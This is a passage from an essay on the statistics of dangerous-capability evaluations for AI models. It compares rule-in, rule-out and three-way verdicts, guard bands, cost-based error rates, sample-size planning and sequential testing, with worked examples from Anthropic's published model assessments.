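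The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 65% and the threshold is 50%. On a test with 42 tasks and a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, the one-sided 95% lower bound would exceed the threshold in about 86% of evaluations. With only 10 tasks of the same kind, it would do so in about 38%. A developer who wants to avoid new duties therefore benefits from a small test under the rule-in rule. Under the rule-out rule, a small test hurts the developer. If the model's true pass rate is 35%, the one-sided 95% upper bound would fall below the threshold in about 86% of evaluations with 42 tasks, but in only about 38% with 10.

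This is a good reason to prefer the rule-out rule for dangerous capabilities. The rule's drawback is that a harmless model can trigger expensive safeguards just because good tests are hard to build. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company, but the company used the point-estimate rule for the 42 software problems.

### The verdict on the 42 problems

Claude Opus 4 scored 39.5% against the threshold of 50%. The point estimate is below the threshold and no lower bound comes near it, so only the rule-out verdict is in doubt. It depends on the target quantity, the correlation between trials of one problem, and whether the evaluator uses a one-sided or a two-sided bound:

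| Interval | One-sided 95% upper bound | Verdict | Two-sided 95% upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 43.4% | Ruled out | 44.2% | Ruled out |
| Fixed suite, correlation 0.48 | 42.4% | Ruled out | 42.9% | Ruled out |
| Population, correlation 0.48 | **48.6%** | **Ruled out** | **50.3%** | **Not ruled out** |
| Population, correlation 0.72 | 50.3% | Not ruled out | 52.3% | Not ruled out |

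If the threshold concerns only these 42 problems, the model is below it by any reasonable standard. For the wider class of tasks, using the borrowed correlation of 0.48, the result depends on whether the evaluator uses a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound suits a test meant only to rule out a capability, as long as the evaluator chose it before seeing the score.

The one-sided bound stays below 50% for any correlation up to about 0.68, or 0.65 with the multiplier from Student's t distribution. Several agents in EpiBench, a suite of epigenomics problems, had higher correlations than that. Claude Opus 4 is therefore probably below 50% on the wider class, but confirming this at the 5% level would require the pass counts for each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 36.7%, the upper bound at a correlation of 0.48 is 45.6%, or 47.3% with the t multiplier, so both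 bounds rule out the capability.

### Allowing an undecided verdict

A three-way rule combines the rule-in and rule-out tests. The evaluator rules the capability in if the lower bound is above the threshold, rules it out if the upper bound is below the threshold, and otherwise reports the result as undecided. With two-sided limits, Claude Opus 4's result on the wider class of tasks would be undecided.

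Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, applied a rule of this type to self-driving car software that finds other cars in laser scans of the road. The software rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a cutoff, and the safety target limits the share of wrong detections among those it accepts. Patel and Jung asked whether a cutoff chosen under one condition, such as clear weather, would still meet the target under another, such as rain. Their verdict is "applicable" if the whole interval for the share of wrong detections is within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" otherwise.

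Patel and Jung's verdicts depended on which unit they treated as independent. When they counted single frames, the data showed that some cutoffs missed the target in rain and at long distance. But frames from one drive resemble each other, as trials of one task do. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that the target was met at any limit, and none of the "not applicable" verdicts remained.

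When the verdict is undecided, the developer still has to choose which safeguards to apply, so the rule should include a default. If undecided models get the stricter safeguards, the three-way rule has the same practical effect as the rule-out rule, but the public also learns which models have shown the capability and which only might have it. If undecided models get no new safeguards, the burden of proof moves back to whoever is worried about them.

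The developer can also test again, but the number of tests needs a limit. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of being wrongly ruled out in one evaluation. If the developer keeps trying new suites and reports the first favorable result, that chance grows to about 10% with two suites and 40% with ten. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of suites in advance and combining all their results into one estimate.

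Anthropic's three-zone rule for its long virology tasks leaves scores between 50% and 80% undecided. Anthropic reported scores of 55% and 63.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, while Claude Opus 4 had one score in the undecided zone and one above 80%. To decide about Sonnet 4, Anthropic looked at other evidence, including the assessment of biosecurity experts, who found it about as helpful as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It released the model without the stricter safeguards. The zones do not depend on the size of the test, so a score of 81% from a handful of attempts would rule the capability in, even though its confidence interval might extend far below 80%.

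### How often each rule gives the wrong verdict

An operating characteristic curve shows the chance of each verdict for every possible true pass rate. It lets an evaluator compare decision rules before running any trials.

Factories face the same problem when they approve a production process. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied an index called Cpk, which measures how comfortably a process keeps its products within the specified limits. Many companies approve a process if its estimated index is at least 1.33, often after measuring only 20 to 50 items. Jiang and Yang showed that the chance of approval is approximately

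Φ(√n × (C − C₀) / σ),

where C is the true index, C₀ is the threshold, n is the number of items, σ describes how much the estimate varies, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the true index is exactly at the threshold, C − C₀ is zero and the chance of approval is 50%, whatever the value of n. More measurements narrow the range of true values for which the verdict is unreliable, in proportion to 1/√n, but they never remove the coin toss at the threshold itself.

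To see how common such cases are, Jiang and Yang took 880 dimensions from a manufacturing dataset, each with 32 measurements, and resampled each dimension's measurements 5,000 times. Most verdicts were stable, but for 7.8% of the dimensions, those with an index close to 1.33, the less common verdict appeared in more than a fifth of the resamples.

The chance that a measured pass rate exceeds the threshold T is roughly Φ((p − T) / SE), where p is the true pass rate and SE is the standard error. The next table applies this formula to a test like Anthropic's, with a threshold of 50% and a standard error of 5.5 points. The three-way rule uses one-sided 95% bounds.

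| True pass rate | Point estimate above 50% | Ruled out | Undecided | Ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.3% | 86.0% | 14.0% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 56.9% | 43.1% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 18.2% | 23.1% | 76.4% | 0.5% |
| **50%** | **50.0%** | **5.0%** | **90.0%** | **5.0%** |
| 55% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 23.1% |
| 60% | 96.5% | under 0.1% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| 65% | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 14.0% | 86.0% |

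The point-estimate rule would wrongly clear a model with a true pass rate of 55% in 18.2% of evaluations, leaving it without the required safeguards. The three-way rule would wrongly clear the same model in only 0.5% of evaluations, but it would give no verdict in three quarters of them. Even a model whose true pass rate is 10 points below the threshold has only a 57% chance of being cleared under the three-way rule. Its developer would often have to apply safeguards that the model does not need, or pay for a larger test.

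### Guard bands

Measurement laboratories handle readings near a limit with a guard band, a margin between the legal or contractual limit and the reading at which they approve a product. Jiang and Yang (2026) explain in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* that the international metrology guide JCGM 106 uses these margins to control the risks of false acceptance and false rejection. For factory approvals based on 32 measurements, they calculated that raising the required index from 1.33 to 1.62 would reduce the chance of approving a process exactly at the original threshold of 1.33 from 50% to 5%.

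A guard band is a one-sided bound written as a limit on the score. With a standard error of 5.5 points, the 5% guard band is 1.645 × 5.5, or 9.0 points. The evaluator can rule the capability out if the model scores below 41.0% on the 42 problems (an average of 17.2 solved), and rule it in if the model scores above 59.0% (an average of 24.8). The evaluator can publish both limits before the test, so anyone can check the verdict without doing any statistics. But the standard error then has to come from earlier results, and the guard band will be too narrow if the new model's results vary more between tasks than expected.

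ILAC-G8, a guide for accredited testing laboratories, describes a wider guard band of about two standard errors, which limits the risk of false acceptance to about 2.5%. On the 42 problems, this would lower the rule-out limit to 39.2%, or 16.5 problems. Claude Opus 4 averaged 16.6, slightly too high to rule it out. The guide also allows a laboratory to report a "conditional pass" for a result that meets the requirement but lies inside the guard band, and a "conditional fail" for one that narrowly misses the requirement. Claude Opus 4 would get a conditional pass, which is more informative than "undecided" because it shows which side of the threshold the score was on.

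A developer can also build a margin into the threshold itself. For its second suite of AI research tasks, Anthropic chose a threshold of 0.6 because it was confident that any model scoring lower could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. This margin allows for doubt about what the tasks measure, which a standard error does not cover. It does not grow when the test has fewer tasks, so an evaluator may also need a margin based on the standard error.

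### Choosing error rates by their costs

The usual 5% risk is a convention. An evaluator can instead derive the risk from the costs of the two possible errors. Let M be the cost of missing a capability that the model has, F the cost of a false alarm, and π the probability that the true pass rate is above the threshold. Treating the model as below the threshold has an expected cost of π × M. Treating it as above has an expected cost of (1 − π) × F. Treating it as below is the cheaper choice if

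π ≤ F / (M + F).

Jiang and Yang give the equivalent rule for approving a production process. For the 42 problems, with a standard error of 5.5 points and a uniform prior, it leads to these limits:

| Cost of a missed capability, relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable π | Highest score that rules the capability out | Problems out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50.0% | 21.0 |
| 4 times | 20% | 45.4% | 19.1 |
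| 9 times | 10% | 43.0% | 18.0 |
| 19 times | 5% | 41.0% | 17.2 |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 39.2% | 16.5 |
| 99 times | 1% | 37.2% | 15.6 |

One objection is that people disagree about how harmful each error would be. Experts dispute how likely a missed capability is to contribute to a disaster and how bad that disaster would be. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, which loses money and time, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed capability. The developer therefore has a reason to argue for a low ratio of missed-capability harm to false-alarm harm.

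Any decision rule implies a ratio of how bad a missed capability is to how bad a false alarm is, even if the evaluator never chooses one. The point-estimate rule is right only if the two errors are equally bad, which few people would accept for a weapons threshold. Tolerating a risk of up to 5% that the threshold has been crossed implies that a missed capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. People can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the exact ratio. With the borrowed correlation, the probability that Claude Opus 4's population pass rate exceeds 50% is about 2.8%, so everyone who thinks a missed capability is less than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm should treat the threshold as not crossed. If the correlation were 0.72, the probability would be about 5.4% and the cutoff would fall to about 17 times.

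This reply works when the score is far enough from the threshold. For closer scores, different reasonable ratios lead to different verdicts, so someone with the authority to choose a ratio has to do so before the test. The ratio can also differ between thresholds. Missing a checkpoint that only starts further preparation does less harm than missing the dangerous capability itself, so a checkpoint can reasonably have a smaller guard band. The formula is crude in that it treats missing a model just above the threshold as equally harmful to missing one far above it.

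### Thresholds that are themselves estimates

Some thresholds are based on human performance. For SecureBio's virology test, which uses text and images, Anthropic set the threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%. It gave no margin of error for that average, although a different group of experts would have scored somewhat higher or lower. Comparing a model's interval with exactly 22.1% accounts for the uncertainty in the model's score but not in the experts' average.

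The evaluator should test the difference between the two scores instead. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_model² + SE_human²),

and the evaluator rules the capability in if the lower bound of the difference is above zero, or out if the upper bound is below zero. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic reported at 47.7%, the difference is 25.6 points. The lower bound would stay above zero unless the combined standard error exceeded 15.6 points, so the missing margin hardly matters.

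Statistical uncertainty matters more in Anthropic's test of basic bioinformatics. Experts with relevant doctorates scored 0.623 on a subset of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on the same subset, 10.9 points higher. The combined standard error would have to be below 6.6 points to conclude with 95% confidence that the model was better than such experts. Anthropic wrote that it was "unable to rule out that Claude performs below human experts". But the test was meant to show that the model was too weak to speed up experts' work, and a score above theirs doesn't support that conclusion.

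Checking whether two intervals overlap is an unreliable way to tell whether two scores differ. Suppose a model scores 30% and the experts 22.1%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% intervals, 25.1% to 34.9% and 17.2% to 27.0%, overlap. But the interval for the difference is 1.0 to 14.8 points, entirely above zero, so the data favor the model.

When the model and the experts answer the same questions, the evaluator can often get a narrower interval by calculating the difference in scores on each question and then the standard error of the mean difference. Questions that are hard for everyone lower both scores, so their effect largely cancels out. This standard error accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of experts. If the threshold concerns experts in general, the evaluator should resample both the experts and the questions.

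A threshold can also be another model's score. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4's creative-biology score (0.45 ± 0.08) with Claude Sonnet 3.7's (0.41 ± 0.1). If both margins are 95% margins and the errors are independent, the 4-point difference has a margin of √(8² + 10²), or 12.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −9 to 17 points. The data are consistent with no improvement and with a large one, so Anthropic was right to treat the similar scores as only weak evidence against a dangerous capability.

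Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual rise. Anthropic later reported 0.488 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.524 for Claude Opus 4.5, which it described as a slight increase. Each step was small, but the total rise since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 11 points. Anthropic warned that gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold, so it did not rely on the test to rule out the higher weapons threshold. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would avoid this problem.

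Some human baselines are less stable than an average. For a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people's scores and another at the best score. With 57 people, a 95% interval for the true 75th percentile runs from about the 36th to the 50th score, counting up from the lowest, which could cover a wide range of ability. The best score tends to rise as more people take the test. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded the 75th percentile at predicting how sequences would function, but not at designing new ones.

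### How Anthropic decided close cases

Anthropic's bioweapons trials show how a close score can lead to a cautious verdict. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for people with only the internet and 63% ± 13% for people who also had the model. It calculated the uplift, or ratio of the averages, as 2.53. The company had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would add significant risk.

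The uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The statistics support that decision. The uplift is a ratio, so its relative standard error is approximately the square root of the sum of the squared relative standard errors of its numerator and denominator. If the ± is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If the ± is a margin of error for the average, the interval is wider.

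A later trial came even closer to the limit. Experts with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and Anthropic had stated in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal. With Claude Opus 4.5, the uplift was 1.97. The model-assisted group averaged 0.668, which implies about 0.339 for the control group. If the control group had averaged 0.333, the uplift would have been above 2. The upper confidence bound on the uplift would be below 2 only if the relative standard error were under 1%, which is unrealistic for a trial of this kind. Anthropic considered the limit highly conservative and noted that the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. It concluded that the model had not crossed the weapons threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would like.

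Claude Opus 4.5 was also at the limit for AI research, scoring 0.604 on the suite with a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic's rule required closer scrutiny above that threshold, so the company used a survey of 18 employees, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each had spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic would treat the survey as ruling out the capability if fewer than half of them thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below a factor of 3. None of the 18 thought it could, and the median estimate was a factor of 2.

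None of the 18 employees said yes, so the exact 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who would say yes is 15%, far below half. This verdict has larger weaknesses than sampling error. The employees worked at the company whose model they were judging and probably shared many impressions, and two of them described the model as a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The survey measured their opinion of the capability, and Anthropic introduced it as a new evaluation whose thresholds were likely to change.

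Anthropic again found that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of its automated tests, and relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research job with current or near-future tools. Some thought it would already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and an experimental scaffold more than doubled its performance on one test. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. Under a rule-out rule, a developer should take on such a duty when the case is undecided, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

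By May 2026, Anthropic had made some verdicts about thresholds less important. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the two long virology tasks, one below and one above the limit of 0.80, which Anthropic now called a benchmark of notable capability. The result did not change what Anthropic had to do, because it already applied the relevant protections to such models by default. Anthropic explained that whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less load-bearing" when safeguards are in place.

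Safeguards that are already running make both kinds of mistake less serious, since a missed capability does less harm and a false alarm requires little extra work. This does not help with the next threshold up, for which the developer has not yet applied the safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. It therefore ran only automated tests, without new trials involving people. That saves effort, but any error in the verdict on Mythos Preview carries over to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, and Anthropic attributed one of these results to a grading script that had wrongly penalized Mythos Preview.

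In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It argued that the model was not close to being able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. A judgment like this may well be correct, but an outside evaluator cannot calculate its error rate the way they could for a rule based on pass counts.

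## Choosing the number of tasks and trials

An evaluator chooses the number of tasks and trials before testing, but the choice depends on the variance formula and the decision rule, which come later in the analysis. The formula predicts the standard error for any number of tasks and trials, and the rule determines how small the standard error has to be.

### Calculating the size of a test

The calculation below is for a test meant to rule a capability out, with a verdict based on the one-sided 95% upper bound:

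1. State the smallest difference δ that matters, meaning how far below the threshold a model must be before the test should usually clear it.
2. State two error rates: the risk of clearing a model exactly at the threshold (here 5%) and the risk of failing to clear one that is δ below it (here 20%). The second is often expressed as power, the chance of success, which here is 80%.
3. Estimate the intraclass correlation r from a pilot.
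4. Solve for the number of tasks M and the number of trials per task N.

The bound must be below the threshold in 80% of evaluations of a model that is δ below it. That requires δ to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 20% risk. Substituting the variance formula and solving for M gives

M = 2.487² × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] / (N × δ²),

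where p is the pass rate of the model that is δ below the threshold. For a threshold of 50% and a correlation of 0.48, a test of the population pass rate needs this many tasks:

| Smallest difference | 1 trial per task | 3 trials | 10 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 613 | 400 | 326 | 294 |
| 10 points | 149 | 97 | 79 | 72 |
| 15 points | 63 | 41 | 34 | 31 |

With 42 tasks and 10 trials of each, as in Anthropic's software test, the smallest detectable difference is about 13.5 points. Unlimited trials would reduce it only to 12.8 points.

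Choosing δ means deciding how close to the threshold a model can be and still be cleared by the test. A small test can clear a model far below the threshold, but halving δ roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), confidence in an argument that a model lacks a capability should fall as the model's results approach the threshold. A developer that expects its next model to be close to the threshold therefore needs to start building a larger suite early.

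The pilot doesn't have to be large. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated the correlation from two or three runs on half of their coding problems and compared it with the correlation on the other half. The average error was about 0.1, and using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend 8 to 16 trials per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. The precision gained from more trials matters if the correlation is itself the result, but less for choosing a sample size. For a difference of 10 points and three trials per task, increasing the correlation from 0.38 to 0.58 raises the number of tasks needed from 88 to 107. With one trial per task, the correlation does not affect the number of tasks needed.

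Using a correlation estimated from a different model is riskier. On the assistant benchmark GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. Over that range, the same test would need between 80 and 127 tasks, so a cautious evaluator would plan for 127.

Planners also make arithmetic mistakes. An early draft of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which plans a comparison of AI agents on 144 tasks, gave the smallest detectable difference as 4 to 5 points. The correct figure was 8 to 10, so the planned experiment was too small to test the plan's 5-point margins.

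For a small suite, the evaluator should replace both multipliers with values from Student's t distribution, which usually increases the required number of tasks by one or two. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the t-based calculation after the experiment to report the smallest difference its design could detect. This is more informative than calculating power from the observed result, which adds no information beyond the p-value.

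### Splitting a budget between tasks and trials

Suppose an evaluator can afford 420 trials, as many as Anthropic ran in its software test. With a pass rate of 39.5% and a correlation of 0.48, the variance between tasks is v = 0.48 × 0.395 × 0.605 = 0.115, and the average variance of one trial within a task is q = 0.124. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Population standard error | Fixed-suite standard error |
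|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 42 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| **42** | **10** | **420** | **5.5** | **1.7** |
| 42 | 100 | 4,200 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 42 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.2 | 0 |
| 84 | 5 | 420 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 140 | 3 | 420 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| **420** | **1** | **420** | **2.4** | **1.7** |

For the population pass rate, spreading the 420 trials over 420 tasks cuts the standard error by more than half, while unlimited trials on the original 42 tasks barely improve it. Mustahsan and colleagues explain why by writing the variance as v/M + q/B, where M is the number of tasks and B is the total number of trials. When B is fixed, the second term is constant, so the evaluator should use as many tasks as possible and repeat them only when there are no more. Their confidence interval formula contradicts this advice because it treats all trials as independent, and so gives the same width for every row with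 420 trials.

The opposite advice applies to the fixed-suite pass rate, because the evaluator has to test all 42 tasks and can reduce the error only by repeating them. An evaluator who replaced them with 420 different tasks would be measuring the pass rate of a different suite.

The fixed-suite pass rate and the population pass rate can require very different amounts of testing. To show with 80% power that a model falls below a 50% threshold when its true pass rate is 45%, an evaluator needs 8 runs of the 42 tasks for the fixed-suite pass rate. For the population pass rate, the evaluator needs at least 294 tasks, no matter how many times each is run. If the gap is 1.8 points, as for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the evaluator needs about 55 runs of the 45-problem suite for the fixed-suite rate, or roughly 2,500 tasks with 10 trials each for the population rate.

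Comparing two versions of an agent on the same suite also requires repeated runs. In a power analysis reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. These figures match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs if each version is run that many times.

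Adding tasks helps only if they differ enough from each other. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates an average of about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90, so the design effect is about 40 and the whole benchmark is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Writing another 45 questions for each rule would barely increase that number. In general, a group of tasks with correlation g between them is worth at most 1/g independent tasks, however large the group is, so even a correlation of 0.1 limits it to the equivalent of 10.

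### The limit on what repeated runs can buy

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition can improve an estimate of the population pass rate. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, using two prompts per problem and five runs per prompt, for a total of 15,840 runs. The website's judge checked whether each program was correct.

One run of every task gives a variance of (v + q)/M, and unlimited runs reduce it to v/M. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by at most a factor of

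(v + q) / v = 1 + q/v = 1/r.

Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling. With the more detailed prompt, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. After five runs, random variation between runs of the same task accounted for only 6.4% of the median model's variance, so further runs could narrow its interval by about 3%.

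The ceiling was low because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 for most models and asked for a single answer without tools, so the ceiling may be higher for agents. At GAIA's lowest correlation, 0.304, repeating trials could narrow an interval by up to 45%. At the correlation of 0.48 borrowed for Anthropic's test, the ceiling is 31%, and 10 trials per problem would achieve most of that.

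Spreading trials over more tasks is best only if new tasks cost nothing. If writing and checking a task costs c and running one trial costs d, then M tasks with N trials each cost M(c + Nd). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to (v + q/N)(c + Nd), which is lowest when

N = √(qc / (vd)).

With r = 0.48, ten trials per task is best when a new task costs about 92 times as much as a trial, and about three is best when it costs 10 times as much. At a cost ratio of 100, running 5 or 20 trials per task instead of 10 widens the interval by only about 2% for the same budget, but running one widens it by 31%. Even when repetition is inefficient, two or three trials per task are useful because they let the evaluator estimate the correlation and the fixed-suite interval.

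### Sample sizes for negative findings

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a negative finding as a one-sided test. For repeated trials of one task, this gives the same result as checking whether the exact upper bound is below the threshold. A test is underpowered if it would often fail to rule out a capability that the model lacks. The paper finds that several widely cited negative evaluations are underpowered at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims.

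Repeated trials of one task show how power depends on the design. With a threshold of 20%, as in Anthropic's test of removing near-duplicate lines, the smallest possible test has 14 trials and allows no passes:

| Trials | Most passes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 20% | Chance of clearing a model at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 81% |
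| 37 | 3 | 4.5% | 89% |

Every row keeps the risk of wrongly clearing the model below 5%. But with only 14 trials, a developer would fail to clear a model with a true pass rate of 5% about half the time. The developer would need 30 trials to have at least an 80% chance of clearing that model.

Rare successes need far more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a result with no harmful outputs provides when the evaluator compares two possibilities: a rate of concern and an acceptable rate half as high. The required strength of evidence depends on the costs of the two errors. If missing a danger is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, the result must shift the odds 100-fold. For a rate of concern p, this takes

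n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

independent trials, all without a success. The usual 5% standard, which leads to the rule of three, needs about a third as many:

| Rate of concern | Trials for the 5% standard | Trials to shift the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The numbers in the last column are large partly because the two possibilities are so similar. Distinguishing a model that succeeds 1% of the time from one that never succeeds would take only 459 trials. A model at the acceptable rate of 0.5% would have only a 1% chance of no successes in 915 trials, so the test is practical only for models whose rate is far below what Kaur treats as acceptable.

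Kaur also calculated the power of eight safety evaluation suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It was 15% for XSTest (250 prompts), 19% for HarmBench (400), 23% for AdvBench (520) and 59% for SafetyBench (2,100). Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models being compared. These figures describe only the effect of sample size, because the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Showing that one model is safer than another is also harder than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, which rules out a rate of 1%.

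These calculations assume independent trials. If a model always solved 1% of a class of tasks and never solved the rest, the evaluator would need 299 different tasks to meet the 5% standard, and few suites of long agent tasks are that large. Running more trials on a smaller set of tasks would not help.

Better elicitation can reduce the number of trials needed. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign (an organized attempt to make a model do something harmful) succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable, so three failures would meet the 100-fold standard. The evaluator has to repeat the whole campaign independently, for example with different people. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial because each depends on the answers before it.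 Measuring the 90% success rate requires a model already known to have the capability.

### Adding trials after seeing the results

Suppose a developer runs the 14-trial test from the table above and the model passes once. The developer then extends the test to 22, 30 and finally 37 trials, stopping as soon as the total number of passes is within the limit for that row. Each row has an error rate below 5%, but a model with a true pass rate of 20% has a 9.8% chance of meeting at least one of the four limits, because the developer gets four chances at a favorable result and ignores the unfavorable ones.

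A sequential test allows the evaluator to check the results repeatedly without inflating the error. In the sequential probability ratio test, the evaluator chooses two pass rates in advance, such as 20% at the threshold and 5% clearly below it. After every trial, the evaluator updates a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better 5% explains the results than 20% does:

- After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.
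- After a failure, multiply it by 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875.

The evaluator rules the capability out if the ratio reaches an upper limit, and stops without ruling it out if the ratio falls to a lower limit. For target error rates of 5% and 20%, the usual limits are 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. They translate into simple counts:

| Passes so far | Rule out at trial | Stop without ruling out if the latest pass came by trial |
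|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | – |
| 1 | 26 | – |
| 2 | 35 | 9 |
| 3 | 44 | 18 |
| 4 | 53 | 27 |

The method works because the ratio does not grow on average for a model at the threshold. At a true pass rate of 20%, its average multiplier is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 1.1875 = 1. A ratio with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many times the evaluator checks it, so an upper limit of 20 would guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. The usual limit of 16 is an approximation, but in this example it also keeps the error rate just below 5%.

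The sequential test has an 88% chance of clearing a model with a true pass rate of 5%, after about 25 trials on average. The fixed test with almost the same power needs 37. If the model never passes, the sequential test stops after 17 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. An individual sequential test can take longer than a fixed one, but the evaluator can set a maximum number of trials and treat the capability as not ruled out if the test is still undecided at that point.

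The guarantee requires the two pass rates to stay fixed. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a version that re-estimates them during the run and describes it as a heuristic with no guaranteed error rates. For a population pass rate, each new trial should also use a new task drawn at random. If the evaluator reuses tasks, repeated information enters the ratio as new evidence.

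A confidence sequence provides the same protection for intervals. It is a series of intervals, updated after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs one for the fixed-suite pass rate. The paper's method uses earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, but on some datasets choosing questions at random narrowed the intervals faster.

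Agent trials often run in parallel, so checking the results after each one may be impractical. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) instead check after each batch. They fix the maximum number of checks in advance and use the same larger multiplier for the confidence interval at each check. With five equally spaced checks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.41 instead of 1.96. One of their rules stops the test when the model's score is confidently above or below a threshold.

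Arviv and colleagues analyzed results from 206 vision-language models and found that stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of running 31 benchmarks in full. Running them in full gives far more precision than a 2.5-point margin requires, so an evaluator with only 42 tasks can save much less by stopping early.

### Many thresholds and many versions of a model

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, which raises the chance of an error just as repeated testing on new suites does. With ten independent tests at a 5% error rate, a model exactly at every threshold has a 40% chance of at least one wrong verdict. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% per test in this example. This keeps the chance of any wrong verdict at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

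Whether the evaluator needs this correction depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. No correction is needed if the developer may skip new safeguards only after ruling out all ten capabilities. A dangerous model would then go without the safeguards only if the developer wrongly ruled out every capability the model has. Each of those errors has at most a 5% chance, so the chance of wrongly skipping the safeguards is also at most 5%.

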